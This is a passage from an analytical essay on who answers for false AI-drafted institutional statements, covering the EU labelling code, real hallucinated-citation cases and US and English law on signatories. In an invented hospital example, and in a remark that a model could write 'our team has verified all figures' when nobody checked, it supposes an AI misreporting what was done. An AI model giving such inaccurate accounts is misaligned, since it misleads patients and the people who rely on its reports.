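The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), drafted by independent experts and published on 10 June, explains how to comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, and the Commission says the code adds no duties beyond the Act. By 18 November, 219 organisations had signed the section on labelling deepfakes and published text. The European Commission (2026) lists the European Court of Auditors, the National Bank of Romania and the airline Lufthansa among them.

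Signatories to the code put an icon with the letters "AI", or an equivalent label, where readers will see it at once, for example near the headline. The Commission offers free versions marked "generated" and "modified", because people in its user tests found the icons clearer with a word attached. The code says the label is meant to tell people that the text is artificial in origin, not how trustworthy it is. This concedes the objection that labels reveal little about whether anyone checked the text.

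Except for media companies with their own editorial standards, signatories that rely on the exemption must have a policy that names who holds editorial responsibility and outlines how the organisation reviews its texts. They do not have to document each review, although an institution may want to.

The code loosely defines text that needs a label as text that lacks human review and for which nobody holds editorial responsibility. Read literally, this leaves out a press release that nobody reviewed but that a hospital accepts as its own. That release does need a label under the Act, which exempts text only if it has been reviewed and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Since institutions nearly always accept responsibility for what appears on their own websites, the exemption will usually depend on whether anyone actually reviewed the text.

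### A test based on reliance

Whether the law requires a label depends on the statement's topic and whether it was reviewed. A more general test is whether a reasonable reader would rely on the statement differently if they knew how it had been drafted. Relying on a statement can mean believing it, acting on it or taking it as a sign of what the sender thinks. Xexéo describes a similar test from Resnik and Hosseini, who argue that researchers should disclose AI use when it is intentional, significant and relevant to evaluating the work.

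The word "reasonable" matters because Schilke and Reimann found lower trust in nearly every setting they tried. If any drop in trust counted, the test would require a label on nearly everything. A reasonable reader needs a reason other than a general dislike of AI to rely on the statement differently. The drafting might make a false claim more likely, bring in someone else's interests, or remove something the words would otherwise have shown.

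Writers underestimate how much readers want to know about AI drafting, at least when the model led the writing, so the press office shouldn't be the only one to judge whether readers would want disclosure. A hospital, for instance, could also ask a patient representative.

A routine notice such as "Visiting starts at two" needs no disclosure. Staff can check it against the timetable in seconds, and a mistake would waste somebody's trip. Patients would have good reason to care whether anyone had checked an AI-drafted notice about how long to fast before surgery, even though it may look just as routine.

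Suppose the trust publishes a scientific report that traces the outbreak to a sink. If its scientists did the analysis and a model improved their English, readers can rely on the report as much as if no model had been used, though a journal might still ask for a note. If the model read the ward records and decided which infections to count, other scientists would want to test that selection before relying on the result. The report should then state which steps the model did and how staff tested them. Xexéo proposes describing each passage by form, generation and evaluation, which would help here because it distinguishes a corrected paragraph from a generated one and shows whether anybody reviewed it.

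A patient who gets a letter of apology takes the wording as a sign that the chief executive has faced what happened. They would rely on the letter differently if they knew that a model had written it and the chief executive had signed it unread. But a note at the bottom would only show that nobody had thought about what happened, as Vanderbilt's did, and leaving the note off would deceive the patient about what mattered to them. A chief executive can avoid this problem by finding out what went wrong before signing, though the dismissal-notice experiment suggests that some recipients would still think less of the sender. The patient would learn more from "I have read the call log and spoken to the ward" than from the name of the software.

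The woman reading the hospital's statement needed to know whether anyone had checked the number 214 against the log. If a nurse had checked it, the woman would have had little reason to rely on the statement less because a model wrote it. If nobody had, she should have relied on it less even if a person had written it. But readers assume that a human writer had some basis for such a claim, and the AI drafting made that assumption false. By this test, the trust should have disclosed what it did or, better, checked the number against the log, which would have taken a few minutes and removed the reason for disclosing.

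The test and Article 50(4) often give different answers. The table assumes a hospital inside the EU.

| Statement | What the test asks for | What Article 50(4) asks for if nobody reviewed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visiting hours | Nothing | Possibly a label, since it concerns a public service |
| Report on the outbreak's source | What the model did with the evidence, and how staff tested it | A label |
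| Letter of apology | Thought before signing, more than a note | Nothing, because a private letter is not published |
| Statement about the 214 patients | Whether anyone checked the figure | A label |

### A bare label or a note on who checked what

A bare label on the outbreak statement would read "Generated with AI". A fuller note might read "An AI tool drafted this statement. At 5 p.m. today the infection-control team checked the number of patients contacted against its call log." The woman could learn from the fuller note which claim the team had checked, when and against what, and whom to ask.

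The note would have helped even more inside the trust, because nobody could honestly write its second sentence without asking the infection-control team to open the log, where the team would have found 171 names. A press officer can add a bare label without reading the release. The note also makes it harder to blame the tool, because it names the people who vouch for the figure.

Readers might still have less confidence in the trust. In the news study, detailed disclosure notes lowered readers' trust, and Schilke and Reimann found that mentioning human review did not prevent the drop. But "a human reviewed this" is a general reassurance that would have been true of the outbreak release, which the medical director had read. A statement that a named team checked a particular figure gives readers a better reason for confidence, though an experiment would be needed to find out whether they would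 respond to it.

Such notes would be tedious on every sentence, so an institution should keep them for claims that readers will act on and can't check for themselves. If the note covers the checking, mentioning the AI often adds little, unless the tool's supplier has an interest, the message is personal or the law requires a label. The EU rule gives readers less information, because institutions that check their text properly need not tell readers about the checking. The Commission lets them identify the editor in a website's terms and conditions, although it does not accept an AI label hidden there.

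The bigger danger is that a model will write the note as well. Press releases often include phrases such as "our team has verified all figures", so a model could add one even if nobody had checked, just as it reported 214 planned calls as completed. The person who did the check has to write the note, or at least confirm it. Otherwise the trust could publish a second false claim, which would persuade readers that they had no need to ring.

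## Who answered when AI-drafted statements proved false?

The hospital trust's claim about 214 patients is an invented example, but since 2025 several government departments, a police force and two large consultancies have had to deal with false claims that they or their critics attributed to AI. Few of the documents were AI-drafted in the strict sense. In most, as far as anyone has established, staff used a language model to look something up or to supply references. The evidence that a model was involved ranges from a written admission by a chief constable to a passing remark by a judge.

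### West Midlands Police and the match that never took place

On 16 October 2025 Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, a council body that advises on crowd safety, decided to bar fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban, mainly because of disorder when the club played in Amsterdam in 2024. The group met again on 24 October to reconsider. In a written report for that meeting, the force stated that Maccabi's most recent British match was against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but that match never took place.

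Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, gave members of parliament three explanations in six weeks. On 1 December he blamed the error on "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January he told them that the force did not use AI and that the match had come from a Google search. On 12 January he wrote to them that it had come from Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant.

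Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, reported in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* that Guildford had given his inspectors the same denial, but that another interviewee had told them about the Copilot search and called the match "an AI hallucination". The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) added that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that some of the force's main claims about Amsterdam had also come from a Copilot query.

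The invented match can't have caused the ban, because it first appeared a week after the group's decision. The claims about Amsterdam may have contributed. The force had already sent the group a letter on 10 October that included material from an AI search, and Cooke thought the inaccuracies in it were in the commanders' minds when they recommended the ban.

Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the report and linked only the match to Copilot. The other errors included a claim that Maccabi fans had thrown innocent members of the public into the river. Dutch police told the inspectors that one Maccabi fan had ended up in a canal, apparently pushed by members of a pro-Palestinian group. The force also wrote that the Dutch had deployed 5,000 officers, a number that Guildford later called a "professional assumption". Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had shaped the force's view of the fans.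 Officers who already expected trouble from the fans had little reason to question an AI answer that supported that view.

On 14 January the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told the House of Commons that the force's misleading communications included the denial of AI use, according to Westminster Brief. She also said she had lost confidence in Guildford. He retired within days, complaining of a "political and media frenzy", The JC reported. LBC reported that he kept a full pension after 32 years' service.

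In August 2026 the police watchdog, the IOPC (2026), announced it was investigating Guildford, a senior officer and a staff member for possible gross misconduct, and two other officers for possible misconduct. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The IOPC has made no findings against any of the five and stresses that disciplinary proceedings may not follow.

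### South Africa's draft AI policy

South Africa's cabinet approved a draft national AI policy, which the government published for comment on 10 April 2026. The news site News24 then found that several academic articles in the draft's reference list did not exist. On 26 April the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft, saying the failure had "compromised the integrity and credibility" of the policy, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026).

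At first the minister, Malatsi, only inferred that AI was involved, calling unverified AI-generated citations "the most plausible explanation", Reuters reported. His department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, soon blamed "the irresponsible use of AI tools" and suspended two officials while an investigation continued, according to TechCentral. Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* reports that by a parliamentary hearing on 26 May, the department believed it had traced where the false references may have entered the process. Malatsi now spoke of "a massive oversight and a non-disclosure around the use of AI", as quoted in TechAfrica News' *Today's Bulletin* (2026).

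Malatsi promised consequences for the people responsible for drafting and quality assurance, and said "there's a feeling of being misled", according to EWN's *Malatsi says there’ll be consequences for those responsible*. His department misled people who read the draft, though his officials may well have misled him too. In September he gave a simpler explanation, which Whitehead (2026) uses as its title, *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*.

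The department lost about a year. Malatsi withdrew the draft in a notice dated 12 June, according to ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026). The new version is due to go to the cabinet by March 2027, and the public can comment only after that, according to van Rooyen's *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (2026).

A few days after the withdrawal, News24 found untraceable references in a white paper from the Department of Home Affairs. Some combined real titles with the wrong authors and dates. Legalbrief reports that the department hired two law firms to run the disciplinary process and to review every policy document produced since 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT came out. The department soon suspended two officials, bringing the total across the two departments to four, according to BusinessTech's *Officials suspended over fake AI sources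 in government policy* (2026).

### Deloitte's two reports

In July 2025 the Australian government published a 237-page report by the consultancy Deloitte on how the government enforces the conditions attached to welfare payments. A researcher noticed references to academic papers that didn't exist and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. Deloitte then produced a revised version disclosing that it had used Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft service that gives companies access to OpenAI's models. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, writes that the government quietly posted the new version on its website. Deloitte had to repay part of its A$440,000 fee.

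The second report was a nearly C$1.6 million, 526-page health workforce plan for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. In November 2025, The Independent, a local news outlet, found that Deloitte had cited papers that did not exist and credited real researchers with papers they hadn't written. One of them, Gail Tomblin Murphy, had worked with only three of her six supposed co-authors. Deloitte said that "AI was not used to write the report" and that staff had used it only to support a few citations. The province asked the firm to check all of the report's references. When Paoli wrote, neither side had announced a refund.

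In both cases Deloitte maintained that the errors did not affect its findings. That could be true of findings that didn't depend on the false citations, but The Independent found that the Canadian report drew conclusions about cost-effectiveness from the invented papers. Deloitte still owes its client a justification for those conclusions, and saying that it stands by its recommendations doesn't provide one.

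### The Australian age-assurance report

In 2025 Australia's communications minister, Anika Wells, released the report of an A$3.48 million trial of age-checking technology, ahead of the country's ban on social media accounts for children under 16. The Age Check Certification Scheme, the British organisation that ran the trial, wrote the report. A submission to a Senate inquiry later pointed out at least two citations that looked like AI hallucinations, and The Guardian found six faulty citations in a chapter on new technologies. The Czech news site Týden.cz's *Ve zprávě k australskému zákazu sítí pro děti jsou vymyšlené citace* (2026) summarises The Guardian's analysis.

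The organisation's spokesman first denied any use of AI and said that staff had always checked that references were authentic. After The Guardian found four links whose tags named ChatGPT as their source, he said that staff had used it to reword and shorten some paragraphs but not to generate content or citations. He also argued that leaving the tags in amounted to disclosing the use of AI. Few readers inspect web links for such tags, so this is poor disclosure.

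The tags suggest that somebody used ChatGPT to find sources as well as to edit prose. They don't show where the six faulty citations came from, since the spokesman said that the tagged links were correct. His list of corrections didn't settle the question, because it also contained errors. A lead author of one paper on the list told The Guardian that the paper wasn't publicly available in March 2025, when the organisation claimed to have read it. The lead author also said that nobody called "Jamil", whom the report had named as the main author, had worked on the paper, and that the report had summarised it wrongly.

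Most of the report rests on the organisation's own tests, including 28,514 trials of software that estimates age from a face. The faulty citations don't directly discredit those numbers, but they make it harder to trust the organisation's account of how it checked them.

### Where AI is only an inference

In the summer of 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued new conditions for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. Every programme now had to promote "body literacy", which the department described as helping young people understand how a healthy body works. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) points out that the law reserves most of the money for programmes that rigorous evaluation has shown to work, so the department needed evidence for the new requirement. A lawyer for the organisations challenging the conditions checked the seven articles the department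 had cited. Two appeared not to exist, and three seemed to be similar articles from other journals.

In an opinion for the U.S. District Court (2026) in Washington, D.C., Judge Christopher Cooper wrote that the department had cited studies that appeared not to exist or not to support its claims, "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He didn't find that anyone had used AI, and he didn't need to decide that to rule on the motion. His discussion of the footnotes mentions no explanation from the department, whose lawyers had argued that they couldn't fully discuss the merits at such short notice.

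Cooper's *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) stops the department from applying the policy until he makes a final ruling. The missing studies take up only a few lines of the 61-page opinion, though HealthDay (2026) presented it as a ruling about them. Cooper also thought it likely that the conditions were too vague, that they went against other evidence and that the department had changed its policy without explaining why. He would quite possibly have blocked the conditions even if every citation had been real. Common Dreams reported that he did not restore about $67 million in grants that the department had already cancelled. Georgetown Law lists filings in the case up to mid-September, when the two sides were arguing over whether the court should hold the programme's funds.

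KPMG, another large consultancy, published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI* in October 2025. It withdrew the report in June 2026 after the bank UBS, the NHS and other organisations said its claims about how they used AI were untrue, according to *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026). The case that AI was responsible comes from GPTZero's analysis of the report's 45 citations, described in *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations* (Sherman, 2026). GPTZero sells software for detecting AI text, so it gains from such publicity. UBS and the NHS are better sources on whether the claims were false, but they can't know how KPMG came to make them.

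False citations alone don't prove that anyone used AI. People also copy references from other papers without reading them, mix up two articles by the same author, or invent sources themselves. Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026) reports that Sweden's national committee on research misconduct dismissed a case against Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI, after allegations, which she had rejected, that one of her books contained hallucinated references. The inference that AI was used grows stronger when a document has more errors typical of language models, such as real authors attached to plausible titles that don't exist. It becomes certain only when someone who knows what happened confirms it, as the police interviewee did.

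### The cases side by side

| Document | Evidence of AI use | First explanation or response | Reported consequences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| West Midlands Police report | Admitted, and found by an inspectorate and MPs | "Social media scraping" | Chief constable retired; five people under investigation |
| South Africa's draft AI policy | Inferred, then admitted | AI citations that nobody had verified | Draft withdrawn; two officials suspended; about a year's delay |
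| Deloitte, Australia | Admitted | Some references wrong, findings unaffected | Partial refund |
| Deloitte, Newfoundland and Labrador | Admitted for a few citations | Recommendations unaffected | Corrections and a check of all references |
| Australian age-assurance report | Admitted for editing only | No AI use | Criticism in the press and in a Senate inquiry |
| US teen pregnancy grant notices | Inferred by a judge | Too early to discuss the merits | Policy blocked for now, on several grounds |
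| KPMG report on AI | Inferred by a detection company | Withdrew the report | Loss of the report |

In every case, someone outside the issuing organisation found the problem. Journalists found most of them, and a researcher, an opposing lawyer, a software vendor and the organisations that KPMG had described found the rest. Each document had presumably been through some internal approval, which in South Africa went up to the cabinet.

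### Where the blame fell

No issuer escaped responsibility for its statement by blaming the software. South Africa and KPMG withdrew their documents, Deloitte corrected or promised to correct both of its reports, and the police force's chief constable apologised to MPs. Jordan-Dyani referred to "irresponsible use", blaming the people using the tools rather than the tools. Even Deloitte, which was keen to minimise AI's role, never argued that someone else was responsible for citing the invented papers.

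Blame was more uneven. In South Africa the immediate penalties fell on officials the department did not name, while Malatsi, who had published the draft in his own name, was still in office in September and answering questions about it. A suspension during an investigation isn't a finding of guilt, and the officials may turn out to have hidden their use of AI from him. But Malatsi also blamed a failure of oversight, and the overseers were mostly more senior than the drafters.

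The police watchdog's investigation is broader. It covers the staff member who allegedly ran the searches, the senior officer who led the work on the report, and the chief constable, who may have had oversight of it. The watchdog treats all three allegations as potentially equally serious. Under this approach, using the tool, compiling the report and letting it through are separate failures, and one person's failure doesn't excuse another's.

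The force had also passed its claims to another body, which made it easier for everyone to blame someone else. The elected police and crime commissioner told MPs that the Safety Advisory Group, not the force, was accountable for the ban. The committee criticised the group for failing to challenge what the police told it, but the group had relied on them because they were supposed to know the facts. If the hospital trust had given its figure to a health regulator, and the regulator had told the public everyone was safe, both would owe the 43 patients an answer, but only the trust could have opened the log.

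Consultancies faced lighter consequences than public bodies. Deloitte lost part of one fee, and KPMG lost a report it had published to promote itself. This is partly because parliaments, inspectorates and watchdogs can summon a police chief or a minister, whereas a consultancy answers mainly to its clients. Readers of a free report have no contract to enforce. The two governments that published Deloitte's work were also issuers in a sense, but the public had little way to make them explain why nobody on their side had looked up the references.

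### Did denial cost more than the error?

The denial at West Midlands Police may have done more damage than the original mistake. Guildford lost his job within days of admitting that the match came from Copilot, and the committee devoted much of its criticism to his two wrong answers. But Cooke's letter, which listed eight inaccuracies and found confirmation bias, came the same week, and the row over the ban had been running for three months. Nobody can say which of these would have been enough on its own to force him out. The watchdog's published summary of its case against Guildford concerns his alleged lack of care over the report and doesn't mention what he told MPs.

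The denial was also an institutional claim that nobody had checked properly. The committee accepted that Guildford hadn't meant to mislead it, because his staff had not told him about Copilot. On 6 January he said he had "a note" on the subject and that the force had got to the bottom of it. By then other people in the force knew the truth, and he had had five weeks since the first question to find out. The committee called this "a remarkable lack of professional curiosity". He made this error without a language model, by relying on a briefing as the chief executive of the invented trust relied on a press release.

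The other cases give little support to the idea that denial brings worse consequences than admission. The Age Check Certification Scheme denied using AI and then retreated, and by August 2026 the reported consequence was embarrassment. South Africa's government admitted the problem within days, yet it lost about a year and suspended staff. After limited admissions, Deloitte gave a refund in one country but at first gave none in the other. With so few cases, it is safer to say that consequences depended on who had power over the issuer and how much was at stake in the document. Still, a false denial gives investigators a second thing to investigate and people less reason to believe the organisation's next correction.

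### Errors that nobody finds

The cases that reach the news are a skewed sample, because fake citations are unusually easy to catch. Anyone can search for a paper, and a journalist can phone its supposed author. Checking whether a football match took place is nearly as easy. In five of the seven documents in the table, the problem was the references. In the other two, the false claims were about a football match or about organisations that could object.

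The other inaccuracies in the police report show how much harder ordinary false claims are to find. It took the Dutch police, official Dutch reports and an inspectorate with access to some 200 documents to establish that the force had exaggerated what happened in Amsterdam. Most of those claims distorted real events, as careless summaries by people or models tend to do. Their wording gave readers no reason to check them. The trust's claim about its 214 patients is also of this kind.

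Establishing that AI was involved is even harder. Without the inspectorate's interviews, the official explanation for the West Ham error might still have been a Google search. Investigators also tend to ask about AI only after they find something that looks like a hallucination, so they will usually attribute an error that looks human to a person. Journalists looking for AI scandals may make the opposite mistake and blame a model for a researcher's sloppy footnotes.

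The table therefore can't show how often AI leads institutions to publish falsehoods, or whether they do so more often than before. It can't show the usual penalty either, because an organisation that quietly corrects its website, or whose mistake nobody notices, faces no penalty and leaves no case to count.

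## What does the law demand of the person who signs?

In most of those cases no court had to decide what an official's approval meant, because the people involved answered to politicians, regulators or clients. Courts have had to decide it for company filings, lawsuits and foreclosure papers that one person wrote and another signed. Some courts consider who controlled the words, others what the signatory certified or how far the signatory investigated the facts, and others only whose business the words served. The American rules below do not govern an English hospital trust's press release, but they show what each approach would require of the trust's chief executive.

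### Control: who "makes" a statement

Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud, forbids anyone to make an untrue statement of a material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. In *Janus v. First Derivative Traders*, the Supreme Court had to decide who counts as making a statement. Janus Capital Management ran the daily business of a mutual fund. Investors alleged that the fund's prospectuses falsely described its policy on market timing, a kind of rapid trading that can benefit a few large investors at the expense of the rest. Langevoort writes in *Lies Without Liars?* that in-house lawyers at the management company drafted the prospectuses and the fund's trustees met to review them.

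SCOTUSblog's *Janus Capital Group, Inc. v. First Derivative Traders* records that the Court ruled five to four for the management company in June 2011. The Court held that the maker of a statement is whoever has "ultimate authority" over its content and whether to communicate it. According to Cooley's *Supreme Court limits 10b5 liability to companies and company officials*, the Court also treated the name on a statement as strong evidence of who made it. The prospectuses went out in the fund's name, so the fund had made them. The Court compared the management company to a speechwriter, who may choose every word of a speech that someone else delivers.

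Langevoort objects that this can leave nobody liable for a deliberate lie. Fraud under Rule 10b-5 requires a guilty state of mind, which a speaker who trusts a dishonest speechwriter lacks. The speechwriter has that state of mind but didn't make the statement. Justice Stephen Breyer's dissent, which the Federalist Society quotes, would have allowed managers, trustees and officers to make a statement together. The plaintiffs had bought shares in the management company's parent, while the prospectuses were addressed to investors in the fund, and Langevoort thinks these unusual facts may have influenced the majority.

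Langevoort's problem case involves a liar, but there may be none when a language model drafts the statement, because the model has no guilty state of mind in law and the person with authority over the text believed it. A fraud rule therefore does little for the 43 patients whom the hospital never called, however the courts define "make".

The Court narrowed the effect of *Janus* in *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019). Francis Lorenzo had emailed false statements to potential investors. His supervisor had supplied the central content and approved the emails, so under *Janus* the supervisor was the maker of the statements. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, had nevertheless fined Lorenzo $15,000 and barred him from the industry for life, according to Faegre Drinker (2019). Six justices held him liable under other parts of Rule 10b-5, which prohibit schemes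 to defraud, because he had knowingly sent out false statements. As SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* (2019) explains, *Janus* still protects someone who helps draft a falsehood but neither makes nor distributes it.

Lorenzo's knowledge was essential to the ruling. The summary *Lorenzo v. SEC* reports that Judge Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting in the appeals court, asked how Lorenzo could have meant to deceive clients with emails he had neither drafted nor thought about. The Supreme Court majority avoided that difficulty by taking it as given that Lorenzo knew the emails contained false statements. The press officer who emailed the outbreak release to newspapers believed it, so *Lorenzo* would not apply to them.

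### Certification: vouching for a report

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies in which senior executives said they had not known what was in the books. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify in each annual and quarterly report that they have reviewed it. They must also certify that, "based on the officer's knowledge" (U.S. Code, 2010), the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no misleading omission.

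Section 302 also makes officers certify that they are responsible for the company's internal controls and have designed them so that other people in the company bring them material information. They must have evaluated those controls within the previous 90 days. An executive who says "nobody told me" is therefore admitting that the controls they certified did not work. This limits the advantage that the phrase about knowledge seems to give officers who know little.

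In *U.S. SEC v. Jensen* (2016), the Ninth Circuit considered what happens when an officer certifies a false report. The SEC sued Peter Jensen and Thomas Tekulve, the former chief executive and finance chief of Basin Water, a maker of water-treatment units, over millions of dollars of reported revenue that never arrived. The trial judge held that the certification rule punished officers who failed to sign but not officers who signed something false. The appeals court disagreed, reasoning that "one cannot certify a fact about which one is ignorant" and that officers need a sufficient basis for believing what they certify. It ordered a new trial without deciding whether the two men had done anything wrong.

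The judges left open whether a careless but honest officer breaks the rule. Judge Carlos Bea, in a separate opinion, would have required knowledge or at least recklessness, according to Pillsbury's *Ninth Circuit Clarifies Whose “Misconduct” Triggers SOX 304 Disgorgement*. Criminal law does require knowledge for another certificate executives sign, which states that the report meets the legal requirements. FindLaw's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports* lists the maximum penalties as a $1 million fine and ten years in prison for an officer who signs knowing the certificate is wrong, and $5 million and twenty years for one who does so willfully.

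Section 304 of the same Act applies even to officers who acted in good faith. If misconduct forces a company to restate its accounts, the chief executive and finance chief must pay back any bonuses and share-based pay they received in the year after the faulty report, along with profits from selling the company's shares. The Ninth Circuit held that this applies even if neither of them took part in the misconduct. It described the repayment as a way to stop officers profiting from other people's wrongdoing, not as a punishment.

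### Inquiry: what a lawyer's signature promises

Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, whoever signs a court paper certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. In *Business Guides, Inc. v. Chromatic Communications Enterprises, Inc.* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a signatory who acts in good faith can still violate the rule by failing to make that inquiry.

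Business Guides published trade directories and planted small errors in them, which it called seeds, to catch competitors who copied. In 1986 it accused Chromatic of copying ten seeds and applied for an emergency court order. Its president signed the application. The judge's clerk spent an hour calling the businesses listed and found that nine of the ten entries contained no mistake. A Business Guides employee had made the list of seeds by comparing the printed directory with questionnaires that the businesses had filled in. She assumed the questionnaires were right, but her colleagues had already corrected errors in some of them, so she listed correct entries as seeds.

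The magistrate who investigated accepted this account and still recommended a penalty. Business Guides lost its case and had to pay $13,865.66 to cover Chromatic's costs. The Supreme Court confirmed, by five votes to four, that the test is what a reasonable person would have done in the circumstances, so a signatory's good faith is not a defence. As at the hospital, somebody at Business Guides trusted a working document that a short check would have corrected.

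The magistrate did not recommend penalising the company's lawyers for the first application, because they believed the matter was urgent and relied on a client who knew its own directories. But Business Guides then withdrew three of its ten accusations after a few minutes' checking, and the magistrate recommended penalising the lawyers too because they did not look into the other seven. The law firm avoided paying only because it dissolved and went into bankruptcy.

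The rule has changed since then. Its certificate now binds lawyers and people who represent themselves, and no longer mentions clients who have a lawyer. Anyone who later argues for a paper in court has the same duty as the person who signed it. According to *FRCP 11 sanctions*, a judge may impose only what is enough to deter a repeat, and an opponent who wants sanctions must first give the other side 21 days' notice. That gives a signatory time to withdraw the mistake, but a mistake in a press release is harder to withdraw once newspapers have printed it.

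### Invented citations in American and English courts

Judges have had many chances to apply this duty because of language models. The researcher Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions about AI-invented material had passed 500 entries worldwide by the end of 2025, many of them involving people without lawyers. The database has grown so fast that any count is soon out of date.

Drafting and signing were almost entirely separate in *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, decided in Wyoming in February 2025. One lawyer used his firm's in-house AI tool to prepare a motion that cited nine cases, eight of which did not exist. Two colleagues let their electronic signatures go on the motion without reading it. Judge Kelly Rankin fined the drafter $3,000 and withdrew his permission to appear in the case, then fined the two signatories $1,000 each. One signatory was local counsel, a lawyer from the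 area whom an out-of-state firm must usually work with.

A federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers, including a local counsel in Delaware, had broken professional conduct rules over a brief with AI-generated citations, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the local counsel said he had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway. Both judges treated signing an unread brief as a breach, and differed only over whether it deserved a fine.

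Other judges have gone further than fines. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (July 2025), Judge Anna Manasco in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case, reprimanded them publicly and referred them to the state bar. One of them had taken citations from ChatGPT and the other two had not checked them. She did not sanction their firm or two other lawyers whose names were on the filings. A New York federal judge ended a case as a penalty for false AI citations, which harms the client as well as the lawyer. He later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opponents who had uncovered the problem, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports that a Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings, fined him and referred him to the bar.

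Judges can hold a signer responsible without proof that AI was involved. In a decision covered by Human Resources Director's *Lawyer's fake citations draw sanctions in retaliation appeal* (2026), the court sanctioned the lawyer and referred the matter for possible discipline, although it only suspected AI use. Judge Cooper's ruling on the US health department's missing studies also left open whether AI was involved. A lawyer who copied a non-existent case from a colleague's old brief would have committed the same failure to check.

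English judges, who have no Rule 11, rely on lawyers' professional duties and on their own power to refer lawyers to regulators, order them to pay costs or punish them for contempt. The leading decision is *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (June 2025), in which the High Court dealt with two cases together. In one, a barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a housing claim against a London council. An earlier judge had ordered her and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each. In the other, a solicitor had filed a document with 45 citations, 18 of them to cases that did not exist. His client had done the research with AI tools, and the solicitor had not checked it.

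The High Court referred both lawyers to their regulators. It thought the barrister's conduct was serious enough to justify contempt proceedings but decided not to start them. It thought the solicitor's conduct was not, because he had not known that the citations were false. So in England, too, an honest signatory can avoid the most serious penalty and still have failed in a professional duty.

A lawyer's signature on a court filing is a better safeguard against false claims than most signatures because the opposing side has a financial incentive to check every case cited, whereas nobody is paid to check a hospital's press release against its call log.

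### What happened when signing became a job

In many American states a lender must go to court to foreclose on a home, and it usually proves the debt with an affidavit, a sworn statement from somebody with personal knowledge of the loan records. After the housing market collapsed, mortgage companies needed huge numbers of these affidavits. Jeffrey Stephan, who worked for the lender GMAC, testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, or about one a minute in an ordinary working month. He had not checked the records behind the affidavits or signed them in front of a notary, although the affidavits stated that he had done both. People called this practice robo-signing.

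GMAC and other large lenders suspended foreclosures when this came out in the autumn of 2010. In February 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers, the companies that collect loan payments, agreed to a settlement of about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states. Most of it was relief for borrowers, such as smaller loan balances. About $1.5 billion went to people who had lost their homes, a little under $1,500 each. The settlement also required signers to base affidavits on their own review of reliable records, which the law already required.

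The lenders argued that most of the borrowers had stopped paying. This was often true but didn't help them much, because people who sign an affidavit make a claim about themselves as well as about the debt. By signing, Stephan claimed that he had checked. The proposal to sue guest authors for fraud relies on journals' authorship forms, in which signers also make claims about themselves. The hospital's release contained no such claim, so the chief executive who signed it was mistaken about the patients but did not misdescribe their own checking. If the trust responded by adding "I have personally verified these figures" above the signature and changed nothing else, it would invite robo-signing.

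The companies, which had set the pace of signing, bore most of the cost of the robo-signing settlement, but prosecutors pursued some individuals for worse conduct. Lorraine Brown, who ran the document company DocX, was sentenced to five years in prison in 2013 for a scheme in which employees forged other people's signatures on mortgage papers.

### Attribution: the organisation answers whoever signed

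Nobody signed the statement at issue in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website, which suggested that he could book a flight and apply for a reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada employees later told him that the airline didn't allow this. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected that argument and treated the chatbot as part of the website, for which Air Canada was responsible.

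Air Canada had also pointed out that the correct rule was on another page. According to Business Law Today, the tribunal answered that customers need not check one part of a company's website against another. Moffatt received about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. Business Law Today notes that this was not a court decision, and a small-claims ruling does not bind other judges. The tribunal found Air Canada negligent because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a defence.

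For a hospital in England, the closest authority is *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), which did not involve AI. A man with a head injury went to an emergency department, where a receptionist told him that he would wait four or five hours, but a nurse would have seen him within half an hour. He left after 19 minutes, collapsed at home and suffered permanent brain damage. The UK Supreme Court held that the trust had a duty to take reasonable care not to give patients misleading information about waiting times, and that it had breached that duty. It didn't matter that the information came from a receptionist rather than a doctor.

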